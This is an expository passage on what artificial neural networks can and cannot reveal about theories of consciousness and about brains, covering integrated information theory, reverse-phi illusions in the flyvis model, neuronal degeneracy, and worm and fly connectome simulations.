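Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, assigns a physical system a quantity, Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much more the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states than its parts would if the system were cut at its weakest point. A system in which influence runs only one way has a Φ of zero.

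In integrated information theory, Φ depends on which physical parts affect which, and a file of weights doesn't specify this. The same weights could run on an ordinary processor or on a chip whose components are wired like the network. The activations would be the same, but Φ could be very different. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked through a tiny example in which a simple computer perfectly simulates another system. According to the theory, the computer breaks up into many small parts and lacks the integrated structure of the system it simulates.

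The complete wiring diagram that Jonas and Kording had for their microprocessor would be closer to the right evidence. But calculating Φ exactly means comparing the possible ways to divide a system, and the number of ways grows so fast that the calculation can be impractical for even a few dozen parts.

For biological theories of consciousness, the important fact is that computer chips aren't alive, which we know without looking inside a model. John Searle argued that brains cause consciousness through their biology, and that simulating a brain would no more produce experience than simulating a storm would make anything wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that experience may depend on how living bodies maintain themselves, for example through metabolism. Such views are hard to test on networks until their defenders say which feature of life matters, because a program might keep its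 own state within safe limits but cannot metabolize.

### What a verdict can and can't test

If all sides agreed that the J-space meets every condition for a global workspace, a workspace theorist would have reason to call Claude conscious, but Tononi and Searle would not. Their disagreement isn't about any weight, activation or output, so further measurements of Claude could not show which of them is right. The dispute would continue even if everyone accepted the same algorithm, which makes it a different problem from finding two algorithms that fit one network.

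Researchers can compare a person's brain activity when they report seeing a picture with their brain activity when a picture is shown too briefly for them to notice. This works because we already accept that the participants are conscious and that their reports are mostly right. Researchers can't rely on a language model's reports in the same way, because the model learned from many human descriptions of experience, and its later training affects whether it outputs claims or denials of having inner states, as the result with Gemma's refusals shows.

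The best reply is that, even without a known answer, a theory can turn out to be too vague to apply, as global workspace theory is on the question of feedback, or its parts can fit badly together. For example, philosophers have long asked higher-order theorists what someone experiences if the higher-order thought is mistaken. Does a person who sees green but represents herself as seeing red experience green, red or nothing? Such cases are hard to arrange in people. If researchers found real higher-order representations in a network, they could produce mismatches at will, and the theory's defenders would have to say what each one implies. (A model that says "apple" after an injection of "bread" isn't yet such a case, since it may only be guessing.)

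Researchers have already used small artificial systems to challenge integrated information theory. A circuit that receives a series of 1s and 0s can track whether the number of 1s so far is odd with a single XOR gate whose output is fed back in as one of its inputs. For a series of three digits, a chain of three XOR gates without a loop gives the same answer. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) generalises this result, arguing that any network with loops has a counterpart without loops that responds identically for any finite number of steps but has a Φ of zero. If experiments on consciousness rely on what participants say and do, they could not confirm that consciousness depends on loops. Defenders reply that the theory can first be tested on people, whose brains do have loops, and then extended to other systems.

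In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that very simple arrangements of logic gates, which do nothing anyone would call intelligent, can have a higher Φ than a human brain. He considered this a refutation. Tononi accepted the result and concluded that a large enough grid of such gates would be conscious. They agreed about the wiring and the mathematics but disagreed about whether common sense is a reliable guide to which machines have experiences.

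## Whether findings about networks carry over to brains

Integrated information theory is meant to cover every physical system, so a grid of logic gates is a fair test of it. Most theories of mind are about people or other animals, and how much we can learn about those theories from a network depends on the kind of theory. If a theory is that a task can't be done without some special feature, one network that does the task without it refutes the theory, however unlike a brain the network is. But if a theory is that people do the task in a particular way, a network that does it that way shows only that the method works, not that people use it.

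### What a single network can refute

Trained networks have already provided counterexamples to claims that a task requires a particular built-in feature. Ordinary networks passed the same-or-different test on two pairs of objects without the symbolic architecture that some theorists had thought necessary. They remain counterexamples even if the two-step algorithm that Geiger and colleagues found inside one of them counts as the required feature, because the claim was about what must be built in, and the network learned the algorithm in training. The same network is weak evidence about how people do the task, since they could get the same answers by another method.

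The more common defence is that the network only seems to do the task. Millière and Buckner treat memorisation as the null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out first. Networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no principle to learn, and a language model's training text may include the questions on a test. A network could therefore get full marks without understanding the subject.

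Researchers can check whether a network has memorised its answers by testing it on new questions. The networks that compared pairs of objects also succeeded with objects that were new to them, so they had not simply memorised the answers. Someone who maintains that networks can't really do the task can still suspect a shortcut, but researchers with full access to the network can look for one. If no test result or internal mechanism would ever count as really doing the task, the claim that networks can't do it is true only by definition.

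### An illusion that flies and networks share

In an illusion called reverse-phi, a striped pattern moves in small steps and swaps light and dark at each step. People see it move backwards, and flies respond as if they did too. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested 50 copies of flyvis, a network whose connections follow those of the fly's visual system, alongside ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same motion task. When the pattern repeated every 90° and moved at about 66° per second, the outputs of 37 of the 50 flyvis models and all ten of the small and medium-sized ordinary networks indicated backward motion, so the fly's wiring isn't necessary for the effect.

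Geometry explains why so many systems report backward motion. If the stripes repeat every 90°, swapping light and dark is the same as shifting the pattern by 45°. A step of 4° forwards plus a swap puts the pattern 49° ahead, which looks the same as 41° behind. The backward move is shorter, so a system that matches each image to the nearest similar one will report it. Dhawan added grey stripes, which prevent an exact match, but the pattern still matches a backward move apart from a flicker of the whole screen.

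This makes the counterexample more convincing, but it weakens any conclusion about the fly's mechanism, because many mechanisms would produce the same illusion. Flies also turn in response to a stationary pattern that brightens gradually and then darkens abruptly. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the flyvis models would respond like flies. Only three did for each of the pattern's two orientations. None did for both, and neither did any of the ordinary networks. Dhawan also cites a 2026 study in which most of the motion-detecting networks tested failed to respond as people do to Rotating Snakes, a still picture that seems to move.

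### Similar features and good predictions

Findings might carry over more reliably if networks and brains tend to develop the same parts. The first layers of image-recognition networks usually contain units that respond to edges at particular angles, and many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to them too. Edges are common in pictures and useful for describing them, so the resemblance may come from what both systems look at and may not extend to later stages. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the universality of features and circuits across models among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

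Even among artificial networks, that assumption holds only in part. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks from neuroscience, such as keeping track of one's position. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes networks that learned to switch between four rhythms. One of the rhythms used largely separate units in every training run, but how the other three shared units, and how the network switched between rhythms, depended on the starting weights. Researchers should therefore check that a finding still holds when the same network is retrained before applying it to brains.

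Networks can also predict how real neurons will respond. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses building "digital twins" of sensory systems, networks that respond as the original does, and then studying how the twins work. But a network fitted to recordings can reproduce the recorded activity without working the way the brain does. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* raises this problem for models of the cortex in which each unit stands for one recorded neuron. Recordings cover only a small fraction of the cells in most cortical circuits, so the model may make up for the missing cells with connections that the brain doesn't have. Predicting what happens when experimenters switch neurons on or off with light is a harder test, because two models that predict the same normal activity can predict different effects from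 the switching.

### Neurons that behave alike for different reasons

The same problem arises within a single cell. A neuron's voltage depends on its ion channels, pores that let charged particles through the membrane. In an invented example, one type of channel pulls the voltage towards −80 millivolts and another towards 0, each in proportion to its conductance (how easily current passes through it). The resting voltage is then the average of −80 and 0, weighted by conductance.

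| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance towards −80 | 3 | 6 |
| Conductance towards 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Resting voltage | −60 | −60 |
| After a drug adds 2 units of conductance towards 0 | −40 | −48 |

Someone who recorded only the resting voltage could not tell these neurons apart, but the drug affects them differently. Real neurons have many more types of channel. Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that different sets of conductances can produce similar patterns of spikes, so one can infer little about a neuron's channels from the timing of its spikes. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons that behave alike in isolation can differ unpredictably in how they respond to the same disturbance.

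Biologists call this many-to-one relation degeneracy, and Dhawan cites studies of small biological circuits that documented it as early as 2004. Degeneracy limits what even a perfect recording of normal activity can settle. A wiring diagram doesn't remove the difficulty, because it shows which neurons connect but not which ion channels they have.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram, or connectome, nearly 40 years ago, after tracing the neurons on printed microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey 2026, *Connectomes*). To test how well the diagram predicts one neuron's effect on another, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they measured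 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to pass this test, and pairs for which a simulation based on the wiring predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. Over all pairs, the simulation's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair (an R² below 0).

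One reason is that the diagram doesn't show how strong a connection is, and doesn't always show whether it excites or inhibits. One of the worm's neurons, AFD, has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it by releasing a different substance. Randi and colleagues therefore used a program to find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding connections. The predictions improved but were still poor.

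Some of the missing influence travels outside the wiring. Neurons release small proteins called peptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should barely have reacted. In mutant worms that can't release peptides normally, these responses were weak or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside the wiring.

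The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. However, the worms were immobilised and came from an unusually sluggish engineered strain, so signals in a healthy, moving worm may differ. The poor fit could also partly reflect wrong assumptions in the simulation. The result for RID is more secure because it doesn't depend on the simulation's exact numbers.

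Later models of the worm use these measurements as a check. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a model based on the worm's wiring to group its neurons, and finds that the groups differ from those in the measured signals. This may be because the model leaves out signalling outside the wiring, but the two datasets also cover different neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that control crawling. Left undisturbed, the model settles into a state that favours moving forwards. Another team had also found this bias in the worm's network.

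### What the fly's wiring predicted

A fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, and researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of its brain and nerve cord. Sometimes a diagram alone suggests what a cell does. Kyllmann and Keesey describe the Dm3 cells of the visual system, which had seemed to point in random directions. When researchers sorted them into three subtypes by their connections, they found that each subtype ran along a different axis of the eye. This suggested that the cells help the fly see shapes, and recordings later confirmed it.

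Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built flyvis by combining the wiring with a guess about what the circuit is for (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*). Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell reacts, so they set these by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

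They trained 50 such models. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or dimming light. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. A network with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers could still predict the preference for brightening or dimming, but it poorly predicted which cells detect the direction of motion. The task therefore supplied information that the wiring did not.

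Models with the same wiring and task still developed different mechanisms. T4c, a subtype of motion detector, responds to upward motion in real flies. It preferred upward motion in one group of models, downward motion in a second, and neither in a third. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with the wrong direction performed almost as well as those with the right one. The models with the wrong direction had swapped the roles of two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, one of which should prefer brightening light and the other dimming light.

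One further measurement, showing that T4c prefers upward motion, is enough to rule out the models that predict otherwise. The remaining models are also right about Mi4 and Mi9. Dhawan cites a theoretical result by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) that supports the general idea that, although wiring alone often leaves a network's activity undetermined, recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can be enough to determine it.

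Without such recordings, it is hard to choose between the models. Lappalainen and colleagues suggested ranking them by their errors on the task, since the better models tended to have more realistic cells. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* reports that this is unreliable. When researchers retrained the models, small changes in performance reordered the groups, and the group with the lowest error often didn't match real flies. Dhawan also checked the preferred directions of all eight subtypes of T4 and T5 in the 50 original models. Of the 400 directions, 190 were within 45° of the real one, and random guessing would get about 100.

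### Does the fly's own wiring work better?

Another way to study wiring is to shuffle it and see whether a model performs worse. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) shows that the result can depend on numbers nobody has measured. One of its tests simulates the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. Kenyon cells there respond to particular smells and connect to output cells that influence what the fly does.

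In Liu's fly model, with the best settings for each version, the real connections from Kenyon cells scored 0.09 higher in memory accuracy than shuffled ones. When Liu allowed only settings that fit data from real flies, the shuffled connections scored 0.09 higher. The result depends mainly on what share of the active Kenyon cells belongs to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44%, but with that share the model with real wiring can't learn at all. Since real flies can learn, Liu attributes the failure to the model rather than the wiring.

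Other conclusions held in every version of his comparison. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and the fly's internal compass needed its real layout to keep a steady heading. The wiring data can also introduce error. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that reconstructions of the compass circuit can differ from one another about as much as individual flies do.

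Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly without tuning the network. They took the settings from an earlier model and connected the network to a simulated body by two fixed rules. The simulated fly found 95% of the sources of a smell, even with walls in the way. It found 18% after the researchers rewired the network while keeping each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. This is strong evidence that the wiring matters for the behaviour.

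The evidence that the simulation works like a real fly is weaker. Activating a certain steering neuron on one side turns a real fly towards that side, but the simulated fly turned away. Only 7 of 15 pathways with known functions passed the researchers' tests outside the body. One signal for an escape jump reached its muscle only after the researchers manually added the final electrical connection, which the wiring diagram doesn't include. A smell also activated 68% of the simulated Kenyon cells, compared with 5% to 10% in real flies, until the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

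### What remains open when nothing is missing

Most of these difficulties come from facts that researchers lack about animals and have about artificial networks.

| | Worm | Fly | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Known | Known | Known |
| Strength and sign of connections | Partly inferred from wiring and genes | Estimated from synapse counts and predicted transmitters | Known exactly |
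| How a unit responds to its inputs | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown | Known exactly |
| Influences outside the wiring diagram | Partly mapped | Mostly unmapped | None |
| Activity | Recorded for most neurons in the head | Recorded for some types of cell | Available for any input |

A wiring diagram was enough to simulate the 6502 microprocessor exactly because engineers knew how a transistor behaves, but nobody knows in comparable detail how the worm's or the fly's neurons behave.

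Researchers can have all these facts about flyvis because it is an artificial network. Dhawan disabled each of its 604 kinds of connection in turn, in three ways: removing the signal, replacing it with an average, and replacing it with the signal from a different pattern. Each method gave a list of the 20 most important connections for ordinary motion detection, but on average only six or seven connections were on all three lists. The lists don't contradict each other, since each shows the effects of a different change to the network. But a researcher who reports "the circuit" for motion has to say which kind of change was used to identify it.

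Dhawan also searched for small groups of cell types that could keep most of the motion detectors working without the rest of the network. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models. The cell type Mi1 was in every successful group, but the other members varied. A circuit found in one model may therefore be missing from another with the same wiring, and is even more likely to be missing from the fly.

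Full access removes the kind of doubt that degeneracy causes in animals. Two neurons with the same resting voltage can have different channels, and an experimenter who could measure the channels could tell the neurons apart. In an artificial network, all the equivalent measurements are already available. But no similar measurement would settle whether the unit in the XOR network stands for AND or for a carry.
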